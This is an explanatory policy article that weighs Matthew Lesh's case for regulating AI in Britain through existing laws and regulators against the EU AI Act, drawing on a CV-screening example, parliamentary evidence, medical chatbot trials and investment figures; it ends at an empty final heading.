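# Matthew Lesh's case for light-touch AI regulation in the UK instead of an EU-style AI Act

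## What did the UK white paper and the EU AI Act propose, and what has Lesh said about them?

Matthew Lesh is a policy writer who argued in 2023 that Britain should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through its existing laws and regulators rather than follow the European Union towards a dedicated AI regime. He was then Director of Public Policy and Communications at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London. The IEA is a charity with no party affiliation, and its stated mission includes explaining "the role of markets in solving economic and social problems". In August 2024 the Australian polling and advisory firm Freshwater Strategy (2024) announced that it had hired him as Country Manager for its expansion into London. ITIF's *Matthew Lesh*, a profile on the site of a Washington technology think tank, lists that as his current job, after earlier ones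 at the Adam Smith Institute in London and the Institute of Public Affairs in Australia. By January 2025 the IEA was calling him a Public Policy Fellow, and his byline at City AM, a London business newspaper, gives both his Freshwater and IEA titles.

Lesh compared a British policy document with an EU law. British governments use white papers to set out policy before legislating, or instead of legislating. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the one on AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament voted for it in March 2024, and the member states' governments gave final approval that May. It came into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages.

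The comparison reflects an older choice in regulation between setting rules in advance and providing remedies after harm. A company may not sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and works, whereas a newspaper can print without permission but must pay damages if it libels someone. Rules in advance add costs to every product, including harmless ones, and require officials to guess correctly about dangers that nobody has seen yet. Remedies cost little until something goes wrong, but they work only if the victim finds out what happened and the culprit can pay. Britain and the EU both mix the two approaches, but the white paper relies more on remedies and the Act more on rules in advance.

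### The white paper

The government thought the dangers of AI depend on how people use it, so it proposed to regulate uses. Ministers said, for example, that a chatbot handling customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar program used in medical diagnosis. Each use would be left to the body that already oversaw that field, such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for diagnostic software or the Financial Conduct Authority for automated lending. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would be involved wherever a system handled personal data. Ministers also declined to define AI in law. They pointed to two traits that make it hard to handle under existing law: adaptivity, meaning a system learns patterns its makers did not program, and autonomy, meaning it can act without a person directing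 each step.

All these regulators would work from five common principles. The first was safety, security and robustness. The second, "appropriate transparency and explainability", meant that people should know when an organisation is using AI on them and be able to get some account of how the AI reaches its results, with more detail where the stakes are higher. The third, fairness, covered discrimination and other breaches of people's legal rights. The fourth, accountability and governance, meant that someone identifiable should answer for the system at each point in the supply chain. The fifth, contestability and redress, meant that people affected by a harmful decision should have a way to challenge it.

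None of this had legal force of its own. Each regulator was to apply the principles within the powers Parliament had already given it, mostly by issuing guidance, and to work jointly with other regulators where their fields overlapped. The principles could not extend those powers, and much of the later criticism of the scheme starts from that limit.

A dozen regulators applying the same five principles could easily interpret them differently, so the government kept a set of central support functions for itself. Officials would monitor how the framework was working, keep a register of risks across the economy, scan for new ones, run test environments where firms could try out products with regulators' advice, educate businesses and the public, and keep British practice compatible with other countries' rules. The government proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new statute.

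After an initial period, and when Parliament had time, ministers expected to place regulators under a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have had to consider the principles properly and be able to show that they had, but the duty would not have dictated their decisions or given them new powers to investigate or fine. The government said it might drop the idea if regulators applied the principles well enough without it, and the Conservatives left office in July 2024 without having legislated.

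### The EU AI Act

The Act also regulates AI by use, but it sorts uses by risk and writes the duties for each level into law. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products like ChatGPT, are subject to separate duties whatever their use.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Main duty | Maximum fine (share of worldwide annual turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school, with narrow exceptions | Nobody may sell or use them | €35 million or 7% |
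| High-risk systems | Software for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking; AI in medical devices | Controls before sale and during use | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | €15 million or 3% |

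The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. The Act places almost no duties on systems outside the table, such as spam filters and most video games.

A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already puts through outside checks, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas, which include education, employment, policing and border control. The company that develops the system (the "provider") must then run a risk-management process, check the training data for likely bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") has lighter duties.

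The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no tier for general-purpose models. Negotiators added one while ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was changing the debate. The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

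Under the EU AI Act, national authorities in each member state enforce the bans, the high-risk rules and most of the transparency duties. Governments can give this job to existing regulators. The AI Office, a unit inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

### One CV-screening tool under both regimes

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company trained it on records of past hires, and it has learned to mark down gaps in employment, so women who took time out to raise children rank lower. Nobody at the company intended this or has noticed it.

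In Britain the company needs no permission to sell the tool and doesn't have to prepare an AI-specific file. But data protection law requires an employer to assess the risks to applicants before processing their details in this way. If the tool rejects people with no meaningful human involvement, the employer must also tell them so, let them contest the result and have a person review it. Parliament kept those safeguards when it loosened the rules on automated decisions in 2025.

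After the decision, a rejected applicant can take the employer to a tribunal under the Equality Act 2010 for using an apparently neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage. If she shows that it does, the employer must justify the criterion as a proportionate means to a legitimate end or face paying compensation, which has no upper limit. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also investigate, and the ICO can fine a firm up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaking data protection law. The white paper gave the applicant no new right, but ministers wanted the Commission and the ICO to write joint guidance on AI in recruitment with the inspectorate that oversees employment agencies.

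In the EU the same tool is high-risk, because the Act's list includes software to "analyse and filter job applications". The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never one that profiles people, and ranking candidates on their personal histories is profiling. Before the first sale, the company must examine its training data for bias, when somebody might notice the employment gaps. It must also write the documentation, declare that the tool conforms to the Act, put the CE safety mark on it and register it in an EU database. An employer who buys the tool must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. An applicant whom the decision seriously affects can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the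 Commission proposed delaying them.

Brussels Signal's *EU's vain desire to be AI regulatory boss* (2024), an opinion piece hostile to the Act, correctly said that high-risk applications must be evaluated before they can enter EU markets. For recruitment software, the company that made the tool does the evaluation. No official reads the documentation before the tool goes on sale, but an authority may demand it later and can then order the tool off the market.

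Like Britain, the EU already has data protection and discrimination law that a rejected job applicant can use, and the AI Act adds another layer of requirements. The case for this extra layer is strongest where victims cannot see the harm. In hiring, for example, a rejected applicant usually gets a two-line email and has no idea how the tool ranked anyone else. The case against it is that every vendor must pay for the required documentation, including those whose tools don't discriminate, and that a company checking its own work may miss what it missed the first time.

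### What Lesh has said

Lesh's public record on AI is short. In order of date, it runs as follows.

- 5 May 2023: he interviewed Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, for the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Should we regulate AI?* (2023), a half-hour podcast.
- The week of 30 May 2023: Lesh, in *we shouldn’t take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously*, an article for City AM, answered the public statement in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
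- 26 October 2023: in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023), he responded to a speech in which Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligent AI.
- 22 March 2024: he discussed transparency in AI, and the EU Act, with the business-school lecturer Carlo Cordasco in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), another podcast.
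- 13 January 2025: he commented on the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, under an Institute of Economic Affairs headline that urged the government to "embrace AI".

Two items have no firm date. One is the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) podcast *Should We Fear AI?*, which Lesh recorded with James Lawson of the Adam Smith Institute while he was still a director at the IEA. The other is a policy brief on AI and copyright with the think tank Onward, which Freshwater Strategy announced after Lesh had joined the firm. The IEA also lists an article he wrote for the website CapX on 30 October 2023, four days after the Sunak comment, but the listing doesn't give the article's subject, so it can't be counted as a statement on AI.

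The City AM article is the fullest of these, but only one sentence in it covers the EU's proposal. Lesh praised the white paper for using existing regulation to tackle harms and for rejecting a "super-AI-regulator", which he called "heavy-handed and innovation-stifling like the one proposed by the European Union". He wrote this about a year before the EU adopted the Act, when its provisions on general-purpose models were still under negotiation. His description was imprecise even then, because the Commission had proposed national authorities and a board to coordinate them. The nearest thing to a super-regulator in the final law is the AI Office, which directly oversees general-purpose models and little else.

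His longer argument in that article was against Microsoft's suggestion of a licensing system for advanced models, under which developers would give notice before building one and then go through risk assessments, testing and monitoring. Lesh objected that this would hold back something like ChatGPT for "many months if not years" and would entrench big firms, which could afford the costs and would grow close to their regulators. He made both objections to licensing, not to the EU's Act. The objection about delay applies poorly to the Act, which makes no developer wait for a licence and lets the maker of a CV-screening tool certify its own product. The objection about costs applies better, since a start-up has to produce much the same documentation as a multinational.

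In City AM, Lesh wanted the authorities to enforce existing laws and developers to take voluntary precautions by building in safety features and governing themselves. His October comment was closer to a general rule. He agreed with Sunak about "not rushing to regulate", warned that precautionary overregulation could make Britain "an AI backwater", and said that safety measures would be needed "to tackle specific problems as they arise". He did not mention the EU there.

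The podcasts add less about Lesh's views than their titles suggest. In *Should We Regulate AI?*, his account of the first one, Thierer (2023) recalled arguing that Britain had positioned itself more smartly than either the United States or the EU. Lesh hosted the conversation, but that does not show that he shared this view. The conversation with Cordasco came nine days after the European Parliament passed the Act and is the only item on the list that discusses it in close to its final form. The Institute of Economic Affairs summarised that conversation by topic and did not attribute a position on the Act to either man.

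Existing regulators with wide powers can be heavy-handed without an AI statute, and Lesh has criticised one that would apply the white paper's five principles. In April 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Lesh told the American radio programme Marketplace that Britain had taken "an even more aggressive anti-tech line than even the European Union", according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Matthew Lesh quoted in Marketplace*.

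Copyright raises a similar difficulty. The Onward brief is titled *UK AI at Risk: Why Copyright Reform Can't Wait*, so here Lesh wanted Parliament to change the existing law. Others share that view, some with a commercial interest. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported that a poll by his firm, paid for by a technology trade association, found support for letting AI models learn from public online content. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further in the autumn of 2026. He told an audience at the Labour conference that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and gave this as a reason not to bring in a bill, according to Breese's *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026). Existing British law is stricter than EU law on this point. Since 2019, EU law has let companies copy works they can lawfully access for commercial data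 mining unless the owner opts out, while the equivalent British exception covers only non-commercial research.

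## Are existing laws and regulators enough without an AI statute?

In 2023, Lesh thought Britain should rely on existing law for most harms from AI, though copyright is an exception in his record. He gave his reasons in two short paragraphs of the City AM article. He cited no statute or court case for his views on existing law, self-governance, a single regulator or licensing, so most of the evidence comes from other people.

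### Do existing laws cover the harms?

British regulators come close to agreeing with Lesh on this point. Three of them gave evidence in February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, which published the session as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that his office had "sufficient powers" to step in. He explained that data protection law applies wherever anyone processes personal data, from the training of a model to a health app on a phone, and that new legislation would soon let the ICO demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not immediately think of anything that fell outside all three regulators' remits. Regulators have a motive to say this, since a new AI body might take over some of their work. But they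 usually also have a motive to ask for more powers, and the ICO did not ask for any.

Existing law can also adapt faster than a new statute. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) gave the example of live facial recognition, for which the College of Policing wrote national guidance without waiting for Parliament. The EU, meanwhile, had to revise its draft Act because large language models arrived after the Commission wrote it. Roberts and colleagues also warned that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation it is based on.

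A case about facial recognition has since tested both points. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned faces in a street where he was shopping, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The judges relied on privacy, data protection and equality law, none of which Parliament wrote with AI in mind. They held, among other things, that the force had not done enough to check whether the software worked less well for some races or for one sex. But Bridges had noticed the police van and had the backing of the campaign group Liberty, and most people whom an AI system treats badly have neither advantage. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the committee that ministers were only now looking at rules for a technology first used in 2016.

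The Joint Committee on Human Rights was much less satisfied than the regulators. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, members called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and complained that no single body co-ordinates it. Some gaps lie between regulators. Breeze conceded that certain chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely under the online safety rules that Ofcom enforces. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had argued in 2023 that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator, or only a partial one, to apply the white paper's principles.

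Stephenson's example was the benefits system. The tax authority, HMRC, had used automated checks to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases the claimant had not left for good. Some may have come home across the Irish land border, where the travel data did not record their return.

Lesh has not answered these examples, but a defender of his position could say that Parliament can extend one regulator's remit without passing a general AI law, and that HMRC's travel data would have been just as wrong in a spreadsheet. That seems a fair reply to the benefits case, but it is less convincing for general-purpose models, because the same model may serve a bank, a school and a clinic. Roberts and colleagues feared that regulators would apply the five principles differently to such models and that firms would look for the most lenient regulator.

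A harder problem is that existing law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system, even though the developer may be at fault. If the CV-screening tool gives women lower scores, the rejected applicant takes the employer to a tribunal, although only the vendor could have examined the training data. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to their customers, who are often smaller and less able to spot the risk.

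The best reply Lesh could make, again a reconstruction, is that customers can refuse to buy without a guarantee, and that a vendor whose clients keep losing in tribunals will lose business. A bank with a legal department can negotiate that way, but a shop with ten employees accepts the standard terms. Parliament could instead move some of the liability to developers through a short statute, without creating a new regulator. That would fit Lesh's wish to deal with specific problems as they arise, but he has not proposed it.

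### Money, powers and redress

Enforcing existing laws takes staff. The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to do its statutory job, and Stephenson said it had not risen since. She put the resulting cut at 35% over ten years, during which the EHRC also took on new duties. Ofcom is far better off, with about 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI and machine learning, according to Breeze. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and all must recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Roberts and colleagues noted that government salaries compete poorly with industry's.

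On balance, this evidence helps Lesh's case. If the EHRC cannot afford to enforce the Equality Act, a new AI Act would not by itself give it any investigators. Stephenson told the committee that the government should first fund the existing regulators properly and help them work together. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, has called for a statutory duty, but that would not fund any staff either. In his article, Lesh demanded enforcement but did not mention its cost. One central team might also use scarce specialists better than 13 separate teams, and the government could set one up without an AI law.

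Existing regulators also have limited power to act before an AI product is released. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked the three witnesses whether any of them could refuse approval to a new one. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO has no veto. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), the announcement of its report, the committee treated it as a basic defect that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release that looks dangerous. Lesh would presumably call it a virtue, since he preferred remedies after harm to rules set in advance. Britain does require checks before sale in some fields, such as medicines and the riskier medical devices, so relying on existing regulators does not always mean waiting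 for harm.

Lesh's position is weakest on harms that victims cannot see. The committee found that people often do not know that an AI system has affected them, and that those who find out may be unable to learn why it reached its result. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point to the inquiry, saying that redress would not work for most people.

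The committee wanted organisations to disclose when they use AI in decisions with significant effects and to explain what they use it for. A supporter of Lesh could accept nearly all of that proposal. Parliament could extend the existing duty to tell people about fully automated decisions so that it also covers decisions made mostly by software and approved by a person. That would still be new law about AI, but it would not require an AI regulator.

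### Can developers govern themselves?

Lesh discussed self-governance in half a sentence and did not say what should happen if a developer neglected it. Roberts and colleagues, who published about five days earlier, thought the record of self-governance was already bad. They cited large technology companies that had dismissed their ethics teams when the teams' work clashed with business interests.

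Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provided a clearer test. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got it to produce sexualised images of real women without their consent. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and Breeze told the committee that one question was whether X had properly considered people's privacy. Ministers also acted, and the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that he was proud to have banned using AI to create such images.

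The episode counts against Lesh's confidence in developers, because the safety features he asked for were missing or too weak. But the government responded much as he recommended. An existing regulator used an existing Act, and ministers then banned one specific abuse. The women in the pictures had to wait for that response, and copies of an image can circulate long after a ban.

### The "super-AI-regulator"

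The Commission's 2021 draft proposed no single regulator, but Lesh may have had a newer text in mind. On 11 May 2023, about three weeks before his article, committees of the European Parliament voted to replace the Commission's proposed board with an AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The full Parliament adopted that version in June. But the office's main role would have been to co-ordinate, to advise and to monitor the models behind products like ChatGPT, while national authorities enforced the rules.

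Negotiators then made the office less independent and more powerful. In the final Act it is part of the Commission, which can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, order them to withdraw a model and fine them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the office also supervise AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Lesh's phrase therefore fits the final law better than it did any draft that existed when he wrote, at least for the big model developers. It is still wrong for the vendor of a CV-screening tool, who deals with a national authority.

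Britain's Joint Committee has proposed the plan that most resembles a super-regulator, with one independent statutory body to set codes of practice, monitor AI across the economy and punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counted 20 formal recommendations in the committee's report. One would require approval before anyone could supply or use a system that poses a high risk to human rights. The committee thought that the EU Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for some duties, but its approval requirement goes further than the EU's rules, which let most makers of high-risk systems certify their own products. If the new body classed recruitment software as high-risk, the vendor of the CV-screening tool would need official approval in Britain but not in France.

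Chakrabarti defended the idea by comparing AI to medicines. Nobody would do without a medicines regulator, she said, and AI is likewise a big business that can do a great deal of good or damage. Breeze replied that the answer depends on whether AI is more like a drug or more like electricity, which governments tend to regulate through the sectors that use it. The medicines comparison works well for a diagnostic program, which officials can test against the one job it is supposed to do, but badly for a chatbot that people use for tasks as different as homework, legal letters and company. Lesh did not make this argument, but it is probably the best one for his side. It is still compatible with having a body that finds gaps and settles disputes between regulators. Breeze said that Ofcom would want any co-ordinating body to delegate to it the matters it already understood.

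### Microsoft's licensing plan

Lesh and Microsoft disagreed less than his article implies. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on 25 May 2023, Microsoft called for courts and agencies to apply existing law to AI applications, much as Lesh did. It proposed that a new government agency issue licences, but only for "highly capable" models and the data centres that run them.

The EU Act shares several parts of this plan but leaves out the licence.

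| | Microsoft's plan for highly capable models | EU Act: the most capable general-purpose models | EU Act: most high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the authorities | Before a large training run | Within two weeks of learning that training has passed or will pass the Act's threshold | Entry in an EU database before sale |
| Testing | By the developer and outside experts, before release | Mainly by the developer | By the developer |
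| Official permission | Required | Not required | Not required |
| After release | Monitoring | Serious-incident reports | Monitoring and serious-incident reports |

The last column has exceptions. An outside body must check AI inside products that already need such a check under EU safety law. It must also check some biometric systems whose makers have not followed official standards. Roberts and colleagues, writing while the Act was still a draft, found it unclear which systems would need an outside audit.

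Lesh gave no basis for his estimate that a licence would take "many months if not years". Britain's medicines regulator aims to decide on a new drug within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between training it and releasing it, so a regulator working alongside the developer might have added little delay. Still, "many months" is plausible, and developers now release models so often that a five-month wait could make users miss a whole generation of models.

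Some AI products already arrive late in Britain without any licensing. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blamed regulatory friction. Britain has no AI statute, so its 7% must have other causes, and the AI Act may not account for all of the EU's extra four percentage points.

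Lesh also worried about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape regulation in their own favour. He complained that licensing would protect big firms from start-ups. His suspicion was reasonable, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to the US Senate that same month. But few start-ups could afford to train a highly capable model, and those building apps on other companies' models would not have needed a licence to do so. The danger to small firms would have grown if training became cheaper and the threshold stayed the same.

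Regulatory capture can also happen without licences. A regulator that cannot hire its own engineers has to rely on what a company's engineers tell it. Roberts and colleagues warned that if Britain wrote rules jointly with industry, regulators without enough money or power would be vulnerable to capture.

The government is in a similar position with the most advanced models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that business secretary Jonathan Reynolds argued against a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026 because Britain might lose access to these models. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, to lose its early access to American tools. A handful of companies can therefore influence British law without lobbying, because ministers worry about what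 the companies might withhold. Lesh hasn't discussed this problem, but he could reply that a licensing agency would depend on the same companies for its information, and that a bad licensing law would be harder to get rid of than ministers' habit of deferring to them.

### Has Britain's approach ratcheted up?

Mark Littlewood, then the IEA's director general, was less hopeful than Lesh about where the white paper would lead. In a column for The Times, excerpted in the IEA's *Mark Littlewood writes in The Times*, he predicted that Britain would start with "a fairly balanced approach" and then apply "a ratchet effect to become ever more risk-averse". He thought this might do little for safety and that Britain would end up leading the world in AI regulation rather than in AI itself.

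Both Conservative and Labour governments have promised more legislation than the white paper did. The Conservatives said they would legislate if voluntary measures and existing powers proved inadequate, according to *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Labour went further in the King's Speech of July 2024, promising to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. The bill then stalled. In the autumn of 2025, a witness told the Joint Committee that even the consultation had been delayed and that the government meant to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

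Narrower measures have moved faster. Besides the ban on intimate images, the government tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill on 19 October 2026. Smith, who opposed it, said it would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that much of the detail would come later in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

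*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's defences against AI risks, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system.

But British policy has also moved away from regulation, which a ratchet would not allow. Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions in 2025, and Reynolds has now rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to test models independently before release. Littlewood was right that demands for regulation would grow, but he has so far been wrong about the result, since Britain has no general AI statute like the EU's. The new British rules respond mostly to particular abuses or threats, so it is hard to say whether they confirm his fear or follow Lesh's advice.

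## Would lighter rules than the EU's bring Britain growth and investment?

Lesh wrote in City AM that AI could enable "mass automation and better economic decision-making" and so help with Britain's stagnant productivity and incomes. In his October 2023 comment for the Institute of Economic Affairs, he warned that overregulation would damage inbound investment. A reader could accept his claim about AI and still doubt his claim about regulation, because a hospital in Lyon, under EU rules, can use the same chatbot as a hospital in Leeds.

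### Medical advice from a chatbot

Most of Lesh's examples of AI's benefits were news stories, such as one about a dog whose blood condition ChatGPT diagnosed after vets missed it. He mentioned one study, from April 2023, which found that ChatGPT gave better and more empathetic written medical advice than doctors. He didn't name it, but his description fits *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023).

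Researchers took 195 medical questions from the online forum Reddit that a verified doctor had answered, and put them to ChatGPT. Three clinicians compared each pair of answers without knowing which was ChatGPT's. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of their judgements. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, against 22.1% of the doctors', and found 45.1% of its answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'.

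Lesh reported the result accurately, but the comparison favoured the chatbot. The doctors were volunteers whose answers averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62%. The judges were co-authors of the paper, and nobody checked separately whether the answers were accurate.

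Later comparisons of written answers mostly agree with the 2023 result. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies, found higher empathy ratings for AI in 13 of them, although all 15 assessed only text. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, newer models again did far better than doctors on Reddit.

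Results are worse in trials where people had to act on the chatbots' advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Users left out symptoms, or received a correct suggestion and didn't adopt it. The chatbots date from 2024, and a newer one that asks better questions might help users more.

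Trained users seem to gain more from AI, though not always in ways that patients would notice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians with AI help wrote better notes and treatment plans, at a cost of about four US cents per patient, but treatment failed about as often as it did without the help. In a smaller randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the students' top diagnoses were correct with AI, against 32.4% without it. Trusting AI too much is a danger, as the title of another experiment indicates, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

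Lesh was right that AI can give good medical advice, but his study could not show that this advice would make patients healthier. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such systems with real users before releasing them to the public for healthcare, the kind of advance check Lesh was generally reluctant to require.

### Productivity

Economists have found clear productivity gains from AI in particular jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, cites studies in which AI raised productivity by about 15% among customer support staff and by 26% among software developers, and increased marketing output by half. It helped less with work that needs deeper reasoning, and the evidence of its effect on whole economies is still "early and mixed".

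AI can greatly raise output in some jobs while adding little to a country's total output. Suppose AI raises output by 15% on tasks that make up a fifth of all paid work, and half of firms use it for those tasks. National output would then see a one-off rise of 1.5%. Forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about how many tasks AI will take on and how quickly firms will adopt it. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add no more than about 0.7% to American productivity over a decade, but he relied on experiments with early chatbots. The British government's action plan of January 2025 quoted an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year.

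The share of British businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. Only 10% of those using it said they used it extensively. Lesh's claim about productivity remains plausible, but the national figures are not yet enough to confirm it.

### Has the money gone where the rules are lighter?

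Britain has not become an AI backwater. It attracted more private AI investment in 2025 than any EU country, as Stanford HAI's figures show.

| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Per head, 2025 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2013–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9bn | about $840 | 1,953 | $471.4bn |
| United Kingdom | $5.9bn | about $85 | 172 | $28.2bn |
| France | $4.4bn | about $64 | 84 | $11.2bn |
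| Germany | $3.9bn | about $47 | 92 | $13.3bn |

British AI companies did better still in 2026, raising a record £4.6 billion between April and June, according to Investment Week's *UK AI investment hits record £4.6bn in ‘landmark’ Q2* (2026). Much of the money is foreign, which is relevant to Lesh's warning about inbound investment. Business Quarter's *Foreign investors put nearly £10bn into UK growth companies* (2026) reports that AI companies accounted for 44% of foreign-backed deals in the first half of the year. Young's *Start-ups raise record $17bn but British money misses the party* (2026) notes that British investors took part in just 16% of the large start-up rounds in the same period.

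Ministers and officials give light regulation some of the credit for Britain's lead in AI. City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* (2026) quotes a person briefed on government discussions as saying that the "laissez-faire approach is seen to have attracted investment". That is evidence of what officials believe, and investors may well agree. But the lead is older than either set of rules. Lesh based his optimism about Britain on the researchers at DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010, 13 years before the white paper.

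The timing also fits his argument poorly. From 2013 to 2024, Britain attracted more private AI investment than France and Germany combined. In 2025, the first full year after the EU Act came into force, it attracted less than they did. This doesn't mean the Act helped France and Germany. The French developer Mistral alone raised about $2 billion that year, and a single deal of that size can change a country's total, so ranking countries by investment reveals little about the effects of regulation.

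The countries also differ widely in other ways. British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, which discourages data centre construction, while France has plentiful nuclear power. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, when the Act was already in force, President Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment, much of it for data centres. Britain has London's financial markets and strong universities, and its public sector buys more AI. Stanford HAI counted $1.6 billion of public AI contracts in Britain between 2013 and 2024, against $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France.

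The United States is weaker evidence for Lesh's case than it may seem. It has no general federal AI law, but Britain has no general AI law either, and investment per head in Britain is about a tenth of the American figure. The Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act* says regulatory complexity contributes to the EU's weak tech investment but is probably not the main cause. It adds that American firms are more likely than EU firms to describe business regulation as a barrier to investment.

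Adoption follows a similar pattern. In research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that the ONS cites, about 43% of American workers and 36% of British ones said early in 2026 that they used AI at work. Rates were lower in France, Germany and Italy. But adoption also varies widely within the EU. In 2025, 26% of German enterprises used AI, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), compared with 18% of French ones, according to *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025* (Lefebvre, 2026). The same AI Act covers both countries, so it can't explain the difference.

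When the ONS asked British firms what had held them back from adopting AI, they named a lack of expertise and cost more often than regulation. This mildly supports Lesh's case, since firms under light rules should complain about them less. It also suggests that loosening the rules further would do little for adoption.

### What the EU Act costs

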